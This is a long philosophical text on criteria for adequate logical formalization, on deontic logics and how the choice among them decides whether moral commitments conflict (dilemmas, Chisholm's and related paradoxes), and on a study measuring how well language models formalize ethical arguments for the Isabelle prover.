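Baumgartner and Lampert's criterion does rule out a trick that the logician Ulrich Blau called unscrupulous formalizing. Suppose a speaker believes that cruelty is wrong by definition. For this speaker, "It was cruel" and "It was cruel and wrong" are true in the same situations. A translator could then write *c*∧*w* for "It was cruel", and the conclusion that it was wrong would follow. Correctness alone would allow this formula, but the criterion excludes it because *c* and *w* are not independent for this speaker.

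How far a translator must analyze a sentence depends on the rest of the text. For example, "There exists a mother" can remain a single atom next to "Somebody loves Labhaoise", but not next to "Somebody is a woman". When a new commitment is added, a translator may therefore have to redo formulas that were adequate before.

### Criteria based on inferences

Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda criticize this account in *Criteria for logical formalization* (2013). They argue that treating formalization as an analysis of meaning causes more problems than it solves, and that inferences are a better basis for criteria than truth conditions. They use four principles:

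- Reliability: if an argument containing the formula is valid, the corresponding arguments in ordinary language are intuitively correct.
- Ambitiousness: a formula is better the more intuitively correct arguments it makes valid.
- Transparency: other things being equal, a formula is better the more its structure resembles the sentence's grammar.
- Parsimony: other things being equal, a formula with fewer logical symbols is better. (GAAR's test of the same name concerned unnecessary premises.)

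Reliability is a version of correctness. Ambitiousness is similar to completeness but weaker, since it only ranks formulas and counts only arguments that the chosen logic is meant to cover. The logic may not be meant to cover the argument from murder to killing, in which case *m* and *k* are acceptable. In practice, Peregrin and Svoboda test a formula on a limited sample of arguments and provisionally assume that the formulas for the other sentences are fine.

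Reinmuth (2020), in *Holistic Inferential Criteria of Adequate Formalization*, objects that reliability and ambitiousness cannot distinguish equivalent formulas. The natural translations of "Not all lies are wrong" and "Some lies are not wrong" are ¬∀*x*(L*x*→W*x*) and ∃*x*(L*x*∧¬W*x*), where ∃*x* means "for some *x*". These formulas are equivalent, so exchanging one for the other never changes which arguments are valid. A translator could therefore use the first formula for both sentences. The proof that the sentences are equivalent would then start and end with the same formula, so the translator would have assumed the equivalence instead of proving it.

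Transparency is supposed to prevent this, but Reinmuth thinks that comparing a formula's structure with the sentence's already requires a view of the sentence's logical structure, which the formula was meant to provide. He proposes to assess a whole set of translations at once. The translator assigns a formula to every sentence in the set and chooses a sample of arguments built from those sentences. The assignment is correct for that sample if every argument it makes valid is intuitively good, and complete if it makes every intuitively good argument valid.

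Reinmuth shows that assessing whole sets doesn't distinguish between equivalent formulas either, so he also looks at how people get from premises to conclusion. Someone who holds that some lies are not wrong can go on, "Take one of these lies". Standard proof rules allow this step directly from ∃*x*(L*x*∧¬W*x*), whereas ¬∀*x*(L*x*→W*x*) requires extra steps first. In classical logic, the choice between these formulas doesn't affect whether a set is satisfiable, but it matters when someone wants to show the speaker a proof of the conflict in steps the speaker would recognize.

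### More and less detailed formulas

Suppose a speaker says that every pig is a sentient being, that Ben harms a pig, and that Ben harms no sentient being. These statements are inconsistent. But if the translator uses the atom *h* for "Ben harms a pig" and *j* for "Ben harms a sentient being", the formulas ∀*x*(P*x*→S*x*), *h* and ¬*j* are satisfiable, because nothing in them connects *h* and *j* with pigs or sentience. If K*xy* instead means "*x* harms *y*" and *b* stands for Ben, the second statement becomes ∃*y*(P*y*∧K*by*) and the third ¬∃*y*(S*y*∧K*by*), and a solver finds that the three formulas are inconsistent.

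Brun does not regard the less detailed translation as a mistake. Replacing simple symbols in it with complex expressions gives the detailed one, and in first-order logic a systematic replacement of this kind never makes a valid formula invalid. He requires the adequate formalizations of a sentence to form a hierarchy: for any two, either they differ only in notation, one is a more detailed version of the other, or a third is a more detailed version of both.

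This is why one adequate formalization is enough to show that an argument is valid, whereas an invalid formalization may only lack detail. Likewise, if the formulas are adequate, "unsat" means that the commitments are inconsistent, but "sat" means only that no conflict appears at this level of detail. Brun doubts that anyone can be sure they have found the most detailed formula, because formalizing is partly creative. Before Davidson, few people would have thought of formalizing "Tom beats up Jerry in the attic" as a statement about an event. Baumgartner and Lampert's criterion requires completeness, so they hold that an adequate formalization can show invalidity too. Brun replies that requiring completeness would rule out many routine formalizations, including most single atoms, although a simple formula is often enough for a proof.

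Extra detail can also be wrong. "Whoever harms a pig harms a sentient being" should become ∀*x*(∃*y*(P*y*∧K*xy*)→∃*y*(S*y*∧K*xy*)). A careless translator might instead write ∀*x*((P*x*∧∃*y*K*yx*)→(S*x*∧∃*y*K*yx*)), which means that every pig that someone harms is a sentient being that someone harms. Both formulas follow from the premise that pigs are sentient, so an argument from that premise does not expose the error. Brun discusses the same mistake, in a sentence about the heads of horses, in *Adequate Formalization and De Morgan’s Argument*. His test is to formalize similar sentences in similar ways. If the careless translator treats "Whoever harms a pig is a pig" in the same way, the result is ∀*x*((P*x*∧∃*y*K*yx*)→P*x*), which is a logical truth even though the sentence is absurd.

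### The circularity problem

All these criteria rely on someone's judgment about which arguments are good or which situations are possible. That is awkward if the formulas are supposed to correct such judgments. Suppose a speaker holds the following, with V*x* for "*x* is the parent of a young vandal":

- Only the guilty deserve punishment: ∀*x*(D*x*→G*x*).
- Parents of young vandals deserve punishment: ∀*x*(V*x*→D*x*).
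- Some parents of young vandals are not guilty: ∃*x*(V*x*∧¬G*x*).

The solver returns "unsat", but the speaker sees no contradiction. To defend the first formula, the translator would have to show that it leads only to good inferences. But together with the second formula, it implies that all parents of young vandals are guilty, which the speaker denies. The solver's result therefore depends on a formula that can be defended only if the disputed inference is good.

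Baumgartner, in *Informal Reasoning & Logical Formalization*, calls this the justification paradox. He and Lampert conclude that formal logic can display an argument's structure but cannot establish whether the argument is valid. They hold that when a formula conflicts with an informal judgment, the formula is always what needs revising, and they accept the consequence that no formalization can expose a fallacy.

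Baumgartner illustrates this with the dispute between Bertrand Russell and P. F. Strawson about whether "The present king of France is wise" implies that there is such a king. Russell thought it does, and his formula for the sentence includes the claim that exactly one such king exists. Strawson thought it does not, and treated "the present king of France" as referring to someone the way a name does. Each man's analysis matches his own judgment, so neither formula could settle the question.

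If Baumgartner and Lampert are right, a solver can never show that the speaker who would punish the parents is inconsistent, which seems too strong. The speaker can judge many short arguments, such as the one about Ben, before anyone mentions parents. If they accept every argument of this kind, ∀*x*(D*x*→G*x*) has support independent of the disputed case. The solver then shows that steps the speaker accepted one at a time lead to a conclusion they reject. The speaker can still answer that "only the guilty" was never meant to cover parents. Baumgartner and Lampert would say that the formula was inadequate all along, but sometimes it is more accurate to say that the speaker noticed a problem and changed their mind. The short arguments don't settle which description is right, though they make it harder to dismiss the conflict as a translation error.

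### The reply from reflective equilibrium

Most philosophers who want logic to judge arguments answer the paradox with reflective equilibrium, adjusting judgments about arguments and formal rules to fit each other. In *Reconstructing Arguments*, Brun extends this method to the whole process of reconstruction. Extracting an argument, putting it in standard form and formalizing it are separate tasks, but the analyst can return to one because of the result of another. The analyst starts by presuming that some formulas are correct, uses them to test others, and may later revise the initial ones.

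In *Reflective Equilibrium and Disagreement about Logics*, Brun also distinguishes the judgments people hold before these adjustments from those that agree with the principles afterwards. This distinction makes the reasoning less circular. The speaker's first impression that the three statements are compatible counts as evidence against the formula, but it can be revised. The speaker may decide that "guilty" meant "answerable for the damage", in which case the third statement needs a different symbol. Or they may decide that the formula was right and that they hold incompatible views.

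Baumgartner and Lampert object that if every judgment is open to revision, the criteria of adequacy become rules of thumb, and nothing determines whether to give up the judgment or the formula when the two conflict. Martin's *Reflective equilibrium in logic* (2024) likewise finds the method underspecified as an account of how people justify logical theories.

The adjustment may also be unbalanced. Everyday reasoning is not fully coherent, so any systematic logic must depart from it somewhere, and a logician can usually explain away an inconvenient inference as valid for nonlogical reasons. Weak logics also have an advantage, because the fewer inferences a logic validates, the less often it conflicts with a person's other beliefs. In the extreme case, someone could "resolve" every conflict in their moral views by adopting a logic too weak to derive it. And an analyst who tries only a few easy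 arguments may reach an equilibrium simply because they haven't tested harder ones.

These objections are most serious when people are choosing a logic. Once they have chosen one, going back and forth between a sentence and its formula is a sensible way to improve the translation, as long as the analyst records whether each change affected the formula or the speaker's commitments.

### What a program can test

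A program can apply some of these criteria without human input. It can test whether a solver can prove two candidate translations equivalent, count their logical symbols, and check whether one formula is a more detailed version of another. It can also flag sentences of the same pattern whose formulas have different patterns. These flags are only hints, because a sentence's wording doesn't always match its logical form. For example, "Promises bind" contains no word for "every" or "if", but its standard translation uses both ∀ and →.

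Checking a formula for correctness and completeness requires a person's judgment first. The speaker can label a sample of short arguments as good or bad, preferably before seeing any formulas. A solver then checks for bad arguments that come out valid and good ones that come out invalid. Each mismatch shows that something is wrong, but not always which formula is at fault, because every argument contains several.

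Checking that atoms are independent requires the same division of labor. A program can describe combinations of truth values in English, and the speaker can say which are impossible. Ten atoms have 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask about. But they form only 45 pairs with four combinations each, so checking every pair takes 180 questions. These questions will reveal that a murder without a killing is impossible, but they can miss a dependence among three atoms.

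A language model could answer these questions in the speaker's place. But if the same model wrote the formulas, it may repeat any misreading when it checks them. A model also cannot determine what this speaker meant by "guilty", and in the case of the vandals' parents, whether there is a conflict depends on that meaning.

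## How the choice of logic decides whether commitments conflict

Two people can accept the same formulas for the dinner guest's commitments and still disagree about whether the guest is inconsistent. The guest holds that one ought not to cause serious animal suffering that is easily avoidable (A1), that eating the roast is permissible (A2) and that a promise makes eating it obligatory (A3). Whether A1 and A3 contradict each other depends on the target logic's rules for "ought". Some of those rules imply that a person never has two duties they cannot both fulfill, and moral philosophers disagree about whether that is true.

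### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic, or KD, defines obligation in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. For any given world, some worlds are ideal, meaning that everything obligatory in the given world is true in them. O*p* is true if *p* is true in every ideal world, and P*p* is true if *p* is true in at least one. The given world need not be ideal, so O*p* can be true while *p* is false.

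KD adds two axioms and a rule to propositional logic:

- K: O(*p*→*q*) → (O*p*→O*q*).
- D: O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. Nothing is both obligatory and prohibited.
- Necessitation: if *p* is a logical truth, so is O*p*.

Axiom D corresponds to the requirement that there is always at least one ideal world. If O*p* and O¬*p* were both true, *p* would be both true and false in that world. Necessitation is odd because it implies that there were obligations before any rational beings existed to have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontic logic treats necessitation mostly as a technical convenience.

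Two further principles follow, and most of the disputes concern them or D:

- Closure under consequence: if *q* follows logically from *p*, then O*q* follows from O*p*. In that case *p*→*q* is a logical truth, so necessitation gives O(*p*→*q*), and K gives O*p*→O*q*.
- Agglomeration: O*p* and O*q* together give O(*p*∧*q*). The conditional *q*→(*p*∧*q*) follows from *p*, so by closure O*p* gives O(*q*→(*p*∧*q*)). With O*q*, K then gives O(*p*∧*q*).

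### The dinner guest in four logics

We treat the two facts about the roast, *e*→*s* (F1) and *e*→*v* (F2), as true in every world, because we could not infer anything about the ideal worlds from facts about the actual world alone.

Plain propositional logic has no O, so A1 and A3 become ¬(*s*∧*v*) and *e*, which are inconsistent given the facts, as in the Z3 test for dilemmas. It cannot express A2 or distinguish breaking a duty from contradicting oneself. If the guest ignores A1 and eats, *e* is true and the formulas are inconsistent.

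In KD, the derivation runs as follows:

1. *e*→(*s*∧*v*) is true in every world (F1 and F2).
2. ¬(*s*∧*v*)→¬*e* is true in every world (from 1).
3. O¬(*s*∧*v*) (A1).
4. O¬*e* (from 2 and 3, by closure).

In KD, both A2 and A3 conflict with line 4. A2 is ¬O¬*e*, which contradicts line 4 directly. A3 is O*e*, which implies A2 by D. A guest who accepts A3 therefore cannot remove the conflict by withdrawing the permission in A2.

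Without D, A1 and A2 still contradict each other, because lines 1 to 4 do not use it. A1 and A3 become satisfiable, but only in a world that has no ideal worlds. Agglomeration turns O*e* and O¬*e* into O(*e*∧¬*e*), or O⊥, where ⊥ stands for any contradiction. Everything follows from a contradiction, so by closure everything is obligatory, including both setting fire to the tablecloth and not setting fire to it. This is called deontic explosion. A solver would return "sat" here, and anyone who did not look at the model would think the guest's position was fine.

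We could try to prevent this by adding ¬O⊥, which means that nothing contradictory is obligatory. But agglomeration lets us derive O⊥ from O*e* and O¬*e*, so A1 and A3 would be inconsistent again. For the two duties to be consistent with ¬O⊥, we have to drop agglomeration, and axiom K too, because K and closure yield agglomeration.

Closure and ¬O⊥ remain. Suppose there are two standards, promise-keeping and concern for animals, each with its own ideal worlds. O*p* is true if *p* is true in all the ideal worlds of at least one standard. Promise-keeping makes O*e* true, and concern for animals makes O¬*e* true. Neither standard has an ideal world in which the guest both eats and doesn't eat, so O⊥ is false. A2 still contradicts A1, because A2 now means that no standard rules out eating the roast, and concern for animals rules it out.

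| Logic | A1 and A2 | A1 and A3 |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic without O | cannot express A2 | inconsistent |
| KD | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| KD without D | inconsistent | satisfiable, but everything is obligatory |
| Closure and ¬O⊥, without D or agglomeration | inconsistent | satisfiable |

The conflict between A1 and A2 depends only on closure, so it is hard to attribute to the choice of logic. The conflict between A1 and A3 is real only if the guest's duties satisfy either D or both agglomeration and ¬O⊥.

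### Do dilemmas show inconsistency?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* defines a genuine dilemma as a situation in which an agent ought to do each of two things and can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live and says that both will die if she refuses. Ranking moral rules would not help her, because the same rule requires her to save each child.

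None of this is yet a contradiction, because O*a* and O*b* can both be true even if nobody can do both *a* and *b*. The negation of O*a* is ¬O*a*, not O¬*a*. Deriving a contradiction requires further principles about obligation, and philosophers use two different pairs. The first pair, D and a version of closure that covers whatever an act physically brings about, works like the KD derivation above. The second pair is agglomeration and "ought implies can". If Sophie ought to save each child, then by agglomeration she ought to save both. But she cannot save both, so by "ought implies can" it is not the case that she ought to. The formula ¬O⊥ is a minimal version of "ought implies can", since it excludes only obligations to do what is logically impossible.

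Bernard Williams responded in 1965 by rejecting agglomeration. According to Beirlaen's *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (2011), Williams thought that people who know they are in a conflict believe they ought to do each of two things, but don't believe they ought to do both. This matches their abilities, since they can do each but not both. Williams also held that the two duties are incompatible because of how the world is, not because of logic. Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail to Troy, seems to have a duty to kill her and a duty not to. Williams redescribes these as a duty to further the expedition and a duty not to kill her, which Agamemnon could have fulfilled together if no goddess had been holding up the ships.

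In 1980, Ruth Marcus defined a set of rules as consistent if there is a possible world where people can obey all of them in every circumstance that arises. A1 and A3 pass this test, because the host might have served a mushroom roast. A solver can confirm this by checking that what the two duties require, ¬(*s*∧*v*) and *e*, is satisfiable without F1 and F2. Williams contrasts such cases with a man who thinks he ought not to take part in any blood sport and also ought to go foxhunting. He could not meet both obligations in any possible world, because foxhunting is a blood sport by definition. Running the solver with and without the factual premises therefore separates commitments that clash by themselves from those that clash only in certain circumstances, provided that both runs include the premises that are true by definition.

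People usually want moral principles to guide their actions, but principles can pass Marcus's test for consistency and still fail to do this. For example, defense attorneys have a duty to keep their clients' disclosures confidential and a duty to tell the court when a client commits perjury. These duties are consistent because both can be met in a possible world where clients never lie under oath, but that does not help an attorney whose client has just lied.

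### Denying that genuine dilemmas exist

One can deny that anyone faces a genuine dilemma instead of changing the logic. In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, McConnell (1978) sets out three theses that cannot all be true and rejects the first: there are genuine dilemmas, "ought" implies "can", and obligations agglomerate (if you ought to do A and ought to do B, you ought to do both).

McConnell's opponents point to the regret that people feel whichever way they choose, which seems to show that they failed in a duty. McConnell replies that people can reasonably regret a loss without having done anything wrong. Remorse does imply wrongdoing, but anyone who claims that remorse is appropriate is already assuming that the case is a genuine dilemma. He also notes that we may not know which of two duties is stronger, just as a physicist may not know which of two hypotheses is true, but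 this does not show that neither duty is stronger.

Cases like Sophie's are harder, because a rule cannot override itself. Michael Zimmerman and others answer that her duty is to save one child or the other, O(*a*∨*b*) instead of O*a* and O*b*. This is plausible when someone can rescue only one of two drowning strangers. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) likewise excludes cases in which an agent must choose among equally needy people who have no particular claim on the agent's help, because failing to confer a benefit is not always wrong. But each child seems to have such a claim on a parent, so a disjunctive duty is less convincing in Sophie's case. Alan Donagan argued instead that moral rules contain tacit conditions, so rules that seem to conflict do not both apply.

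McConnell sets aside dilemmas that people create by their own wrongdoing, such as knowingly making two incompatible promises. If the dinner guest knew how the host's roast was produced and still promised to eat it, the promise itself may have been wrong, in which case McConnell would not count the result as a genuine dilemma.

Defenders of dilemmas have to reject either "ought implies can" or agglomeration, and also either D or closure. "Ought implies can" has independent problems. For example, if it held, a guest who had promised to eat the roast could cancel the obligation by filling up on bread beforehand. But rejecting that principle, or agglomeration, doesn't answer the argument from closure and D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dilemmas argues that D and closure have the better claim to be conceptual truths, and calls it odd that most of the debate has been about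 the other pair. It also reports a compromise by John Holbo, who accepts the deontic principles for ideal worlds only. In the real world, he treats them only as encouragement for people in a conflict to look for a permissible option, which may not exist.

D is therefore a premise that the speaker may or may not accept. Someone could ask the dinner guest, "Could you be in a situation where you do wrong whatever you do?" If the guest says no, D belongs among the guest's commitments and the conflict between A1 and A3 is real. If the guest says yes, using KD attributes to them a view they reject, and the resulting contradiction is a false conflict. The meaning of "ought" also matters, because "I ought to eat the roast" may mean only that the promise is a reason to eat it, whereas KD is meant for obligations that remain after all the reasons have been weighed.

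### What agglomeration and closure are good for

Rejecting agglomeration makes a logic more tolerant, but it also blocks inferences that people need. Beirlaen takes an example from John Horty. Smith's country requires him to fight in the army (*f*) or perform alternative service (*n*), and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. Surely he ought to perform alternative service. The derivation is:

1. O(*f*∨*n*) (the law).
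2. O¬*f* (Smith's pacifism).
3. O((*f*∨*n*)∧¬*f*) (from 1 and 2, by agglomeration).
4. O*n* (from 3, by closure).

Without agglomeration, line 3 fails. If Smith also thinks that he may refuse alternative service, a solver would then miss the conflict.

Beirlaen proposes applying agglomeration only when the agent can fulfill both obligations. Smith can serve without fighting, so line 3 follows again. The guest cannot eat the roast and spare the animals, so A1 and A3 do not combine. But this restriction fails if closure remains unrestricted. By closure, A3 gives O(*e*∨*q*), where *q* is "the guest sings". The guest can sing and spare the animals, so the restricted rule combines this with A1 to give O((*e*∨*q*)∧¬(*s*∧*v*)). Sparing the animals means not eating the roast, so *q* must be true, and closure gives O*q*. The guest now has a duty to sing, and we could derive a duty to do almost anything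 else in the same way. Van der Torre and Tan discuss this kind of problem as van Fraassen's paradox. Bas van Fraassen called a similar restriction "consistent aggregation". More recent "adaptive" logics keep the rules of KD in general and suspend some of them only for obligations that conflict.

Closure also causes problems. In Ross's paradox, an obligation to mail a letter implies an obligation to mail it or burn it, which someone could apparently fulfill by burning it. This is odd, but it does not contradict the duty not to burn the letter in KD. The Good Samaritan paradox is worse for consistency checking. Suppose Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed. If *h* means "Jones helps Smith" and *r* means "Smith has been robbed", a translator might write O(*h*∧*r*). Closure then gives O*r*, so Smith ought to have been robbed. If the speaker also thinks that Smith ought not to have been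 robbed, O¬*r*, their commitments are inconsistent in KD, even though the two views are clearly compatible.

One response is to weaken closure. But dropping it altogether also removes the conflict between A1 and A2, because A1 no longer implies O¬*e*. Another response is that O(*h*∧*r*) was a bad translation, because Jones has a duty to help only if someone has robbed Smith. If so, the error is in the formula, and correcting it requires a way to write conditional obligations.

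### Running several logics in one prover

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller define each deontic logic inside higher-order logic, which extends first-order logic by allowing "every" and "some" to apply to properties and functions. This avoids the tedious work of building a separate solver for each deontic logic. The technique is the basis of LogiKEy, a method for developing ethical and legal theories with Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs.

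For KD, the definitions are short. A sentence such as *e* becomes a function that assigns true or false to each world. Let R*wu* mean that world *u* is ideal from the standpoint of *w*. Then:

- O*p* is true in *w* if ∀*u*(R*wu* → *p* is true in *u*).
- Axiom D becomes ∀*w*∃*u* R*wu*: every world has at least one ideal world.

A clash of duties is now an ordinary statement about worlds. D guarantees an ideal world. A3 makes *e* true there, F1 and F2 make *s* and *v* true there, and A1 makes *s*∧*v* false there, which is a contradiction. If the user deletes the line for D, this proof fails, and Nitpick, the system's model finder, can look for a model with no ideal worlds. Logics without agglomeration need a different definition of O, but the same prover can handle them.

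An analyst can therefore test the same set of commitments in several logics and report which principles each conflict depends on. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also use the technique to combine logics, for example when two arguments written in different logics together count against a third. Logics in which new information can cancel a conclusion are harder to embed and often slow the automated tools.

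### Comparing logics by what they can prove

In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) used LogiKEy to measure how the choice of logic affects a language model's formalizations. They built a dataset of 103 cases called BENR (Bioethical Explanations and Normative Reasoning). Forty-seven cases concern bioethics, 24 concern relations among notions such as obligation, permission and necessity, and the rest test classical, commonsense and default reasoning. Each case has premises, a conclusion and an explanation that is supposed to connect them.

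In one case, a patient with a high fever is severely confused and refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The other premises are that you should respect autonomy and that promoting wellbeing is good, and the conclusion is that you ought to give the treatment. According to the explanation, the refusal would normally be a reason not to treat, but this patient is not competent to decide, so only the reason to treat remains.

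A language model translates all of this into one of the four logics being compared: first-order logic, KD, and two logics with conditional obligations, DDLE and DDL_CJ. DDLE ranks worlds from best to worst, while DDL_CJ distinguishes what ought ideally to happen from what ought to happen once someone has broken a duty. Isabelle/HOL first checks that the premises are consistent and then tries to prove the conclusion. If the proof fails, the model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times. A case counts as a success if the prover eventually derives the conclusion.

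| Logic | GPT-4o, all cases | DeepSeek-V1, all cases | GPT-4o, bioethics only | Syntax errors, GPT-4o | Syntax errors, DeepSeek-V1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 39.8% | 42.7% | 12.8% | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| KD | 77.7% | 76.7% | 76.6% | 1.9% | 7.8% |
| DDLE | 51.5% | 60.2% | 38.3% | 12.6% | 16.5% |
| DDL_CJ | 74.8% | 61.2% | 83.0% | 5.8% | 19.4% |

KD had the highest overall success rate, 77.67% with GPT-4o, and needed the fewest revisions. First-order logic verified far fewer explanations, but it did better than KD on the ten commonsense cases, where GPT-4o succeeded eight times with first-order logic and five times with KD. First-order logic generally produced fewer syntax errors, although GPT-4o made slightly fewer in KD.

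With GPT-4o, KD succeeded in three more of the 103 cases than DDL_CJ. Its lead comes from the 24 cases about obligation, permission and necessity, where KD succeeded 22 times and DDL_CJ 15. Some of these cases test relations that are axioms or definitions in KD, such as that whatever is obligatory is permitted. On bioethics, DDL_CJ led by three cases with GPT-4o and trailed by one with DeepSeek-V1. These differences are too small to show which logic is better for ethics.

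First-order logic's low score is a larger effect, but it partly reflects how the models wrote the formulas. They described events and treated "is a reason for" as an ordinary predicate with no built-in connection to obligation. First-order logic can also express the rules of KD if its domain includes worlds, as in the definition of O above.

A success also doesn't show that the original explanation was valid, because the model may have added the missing step. In the case of the feverish patient, GPT-4o's first revision in KD added that you ought to treat when the benefit is the primary consideration and the reason not to treat no longer counts, which is close to adding the conclusion as a premise. KD still never reached a proof, because the model had used a single atom for each claim that something is a reason. Only DDL_CJ succeeded. There, GPT-4o wrote the reasons as conditional obligations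 and added that the duty to promote wellbeing takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous. Someone who holds the original premises might reject that substantive moral claim. Farjami and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people would find the added steps natural.

More generally, a success rate based on proofs favors logics that prove more, whether or not the extra conclusions should follow. A text that contains both O*e* and O¬*e* would pass the consistency check in KD without D, yet it would then be provable that anything is obligatory. The study did not include that logic, but the example shows the problem with judging logics by the number of proved conclusions. That number measures how easily a particular model can complete proofs in a logic, and it cannot settle whether D, closure or agglomeration is correct. Both models date from around 2024 and are several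 generations behind those of late 2026, so the syntax error rates in particular may no longer hold.

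## Duties that apply when another duty is broken

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies when someone has violated another obligation. For example, you shouldn't hurt your friend, but if you have, you should apologize. Laws also contain such obligations. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) discusses Article 36(4) of that act, which concerns "notified bodies", the organizations that assess whether AI systems comply. If a notified body stops meeting the requirements that apply to it, the authority that designated it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. Such a rule is consistent, but the obvious translation into standard deontic logic (KD) can produce a contradiction.

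### Chisholm's four sentences

Roderick Chisholm published the best-known example in 1963:

- C1: Jones ought to go and help his neighbors.
- C2: It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
- C3: If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- C4: Jones doesn't go.

These sentences seem consistent and independent (none follows from the others). Let *g* be "Jones goes" and *t* be "Jones tells them he is coming". The wording suggests the formulas O*g* (C1), O(*g*→*t*) (C2), ¬*g*→O¬*t* (C3) and ¬*g* (C4). In KD, C1 and C2 give O*t* by axiom K, while C3 and C4 give O¬*t*. Axiom D rules out both holding, so the formulas are inconsistent.

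*Critical analysis of the Carmo-Jones system of Contrary-to-Duty obligations* (2010) defines a paradox relative to a logic as a set of sentences that is consistent on a commonsense reading but whose natural translation into that logic is inconsistent. Even a careful translator would therefore produce a conflict that the original sentences don't contain.

The operator O covers the whole conditional in C2 but only the second half of the conditional in C3. A translator might try to fix the problem by moving O.

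| C2 | C3 | Result in KD |
|---|---|---|
| O(*g*→*t*) | ¬*g*→O¬*t* | inconsistent |
| O(*g*→*t*) | O(¬*g*→¬*t*) | satisfiable, but C3 follows from C1 |
| *g*→O*t* | ¬*g*→O¬*t* | satisfiable, but C2 follows from C4 |
| *g*→O*t* | O(¬*g*→¬*t*) | satisfiable, but C3 follows from C1 and C2 from C4 |

C3 follows from C1 in the second row because ¬*g*→¬*t* is true whenever *g* is, so O(¬*g*→¬*t*) follows from O*g* by closure. C2 follows from C4 in the third row because a conditional with a false first half is true.

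Although the solver returns "sat" for the redundant formulas, redundancy creates false conflicts as soon as the speaker denies a conditional duty. Suppose the speaker also denies that Jones ought to set fire to his neighbors' barn (*b*) if he stays home. Written as ¬O(¬*g*→*b*), this denial contradicts C1, because O*g* implies O(¬*g*→*b*) for any *b*. Written as ¬(¬*g*→O*b*), it causes no conflict. But with this form, the speaker cannot consistently deny that Jones ought to sing all the way (*q*) if he goes, because ¬(*g*→O*q*) implies *g*, which contradicts C4.

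The logician A. N. Prior found the problem with O(*a*→*b*) before Chisholm did. Under this formula, if stealing is forbidden, it follows that one ought to commit adultery if one steals. Georg Henrik von Wright, who had used the formula for conditional obligations, replaced it with a two-place operator.

Dropping D does not help much, because the formulas in the first row become satisfiable but O*t* and O¬*t* together make everything obligatory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* also describes a "pragmatic oddity", which affects the first and third rows. C1 and O¬*t* combine into O(*g*∧¬*t*), so Jones ought to go and help without saying he is coming. In a version about promises, you ought to keep your promise and apologize for not keeping it.

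### A gentle murder, a robbery and a letter

James Forrester published a shorter example in 1984. Doe ought not to kill his mother; if he does kill her, he ought to kill her gently; and he kills her. Let *k* be "Doe kills her" and *n* be "Doe kills her gently". Since gentle killing is killing, *n*→*k* is true in every world. The natural formulas are O¬*k*, *k*→O*n* and *k*. The last two give O*n*, which gives O*k* by closure, and D makes O*k* inconsistent with O¬*k*. If the translator replaces *k*→O*n* with O(*k*→*n*), the new formula follows from O¬*k*, but so does the same translation of "if Doe kills her, he ought to kill her slowly and painfully".

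*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) notes that many people have tried to solve Chisholm's paradox by distinguishing when each obligation applies. On this approach, Jones ought to tell his neighbors while he can still go, but ought not to once it is too late. This works less well for Doe's case, because the killing and the gentle killing are the same event.

The Good Samaritan paradox can take the same form. Making Jones's duty to help Smith conditional on the robbery, *r*→O*h*, does not always avoid the paradox in KD. If *h* means "Jones helps a robbed Smith", then *h* implies *r*, and the derivation is the same as for Doe.

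Ross's paradox involves no violated duty and depends only on closure, by which "the letter ought to be mailed" implies "the letter ought to be mailed or burned". Defenders of closure say that this conclusion is true but misleading, because nobody who knew that the letter should be mailed would say only that it should be mailed or burned. A speaker who accepts the premise but denies the conclusion is still inconsistent in KD.

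### Ranking the worlds

Most philosophers now agree that KD cannot express C3. A common remedy is dyadic deontic logic, which has a basic operator O(*b*/*a*), read "given *a*, *b* is obligatory". An unconditional obligation O*b* becomes O(*b*/⊤), where ⊤ is any logical truth. In Bengt Hansson's 1969 version, the model ranks worlds from best to worst, and O(*b*/*a*) is true if *b* is true in all the best worlds where *a* is true.

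For Jones, we can rank the possibilities as follows, starting with the best:

1. He goes and tells them.
2. He goes without telling them.
3. He stays home and says nothing.
4. He stays home after telling them he is coming.

He goes in the best world overall, so O(*g*/⊤) is true. He tells them in the best world where he goes, so O(*t*/*g*) is true. He says nothing in the best world where he stays home, so O(¬*t*/¬*g*) is true. These three obligations can all hold while ¬*g* is true, so the four sentences are satisfiable. They are also independent. For instance, swapping the last two worlds makes C3 false and leaves the others true.

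Doe's duties work in the same way if worlds without a killing rank above worlds with a gentle killing, and those rank above worlds with a brutal killing. The Samaritan's duties do too, if worlds without a robbery rank above worlds where the victim is robbed and then helped, and those rank above worlds where the victim is robbed and not helped. Ross's inference is still valid, however, because any world in which you mail the letter is also one in which you mail it or burn it.

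The cost concerns what one may infer from a conditional duty. There are two candidate rules:

- Factual detachment: from *a* and O(*b*/*a*), infer O*b*.
- Deontic detachment: from O*a* and O(*b*/*a*), infer O*b*.

Using both deontic and factual detachment would restore the conflict, since the first gives O*t* and the second gives O¬*t*. Ranked worlds support only deontic detachment. So Jones ought to tell his neighbors that he is coming, even though he isn't, and nothing follows from the fact that he is staying home. This logic therefore misses some conflicts. If a speaker who accepts C1 to C4 adds that Jones may tell his neighbors he is coming, most people would see a clash with C3 and C4, but a solver using this logic returns "sat".

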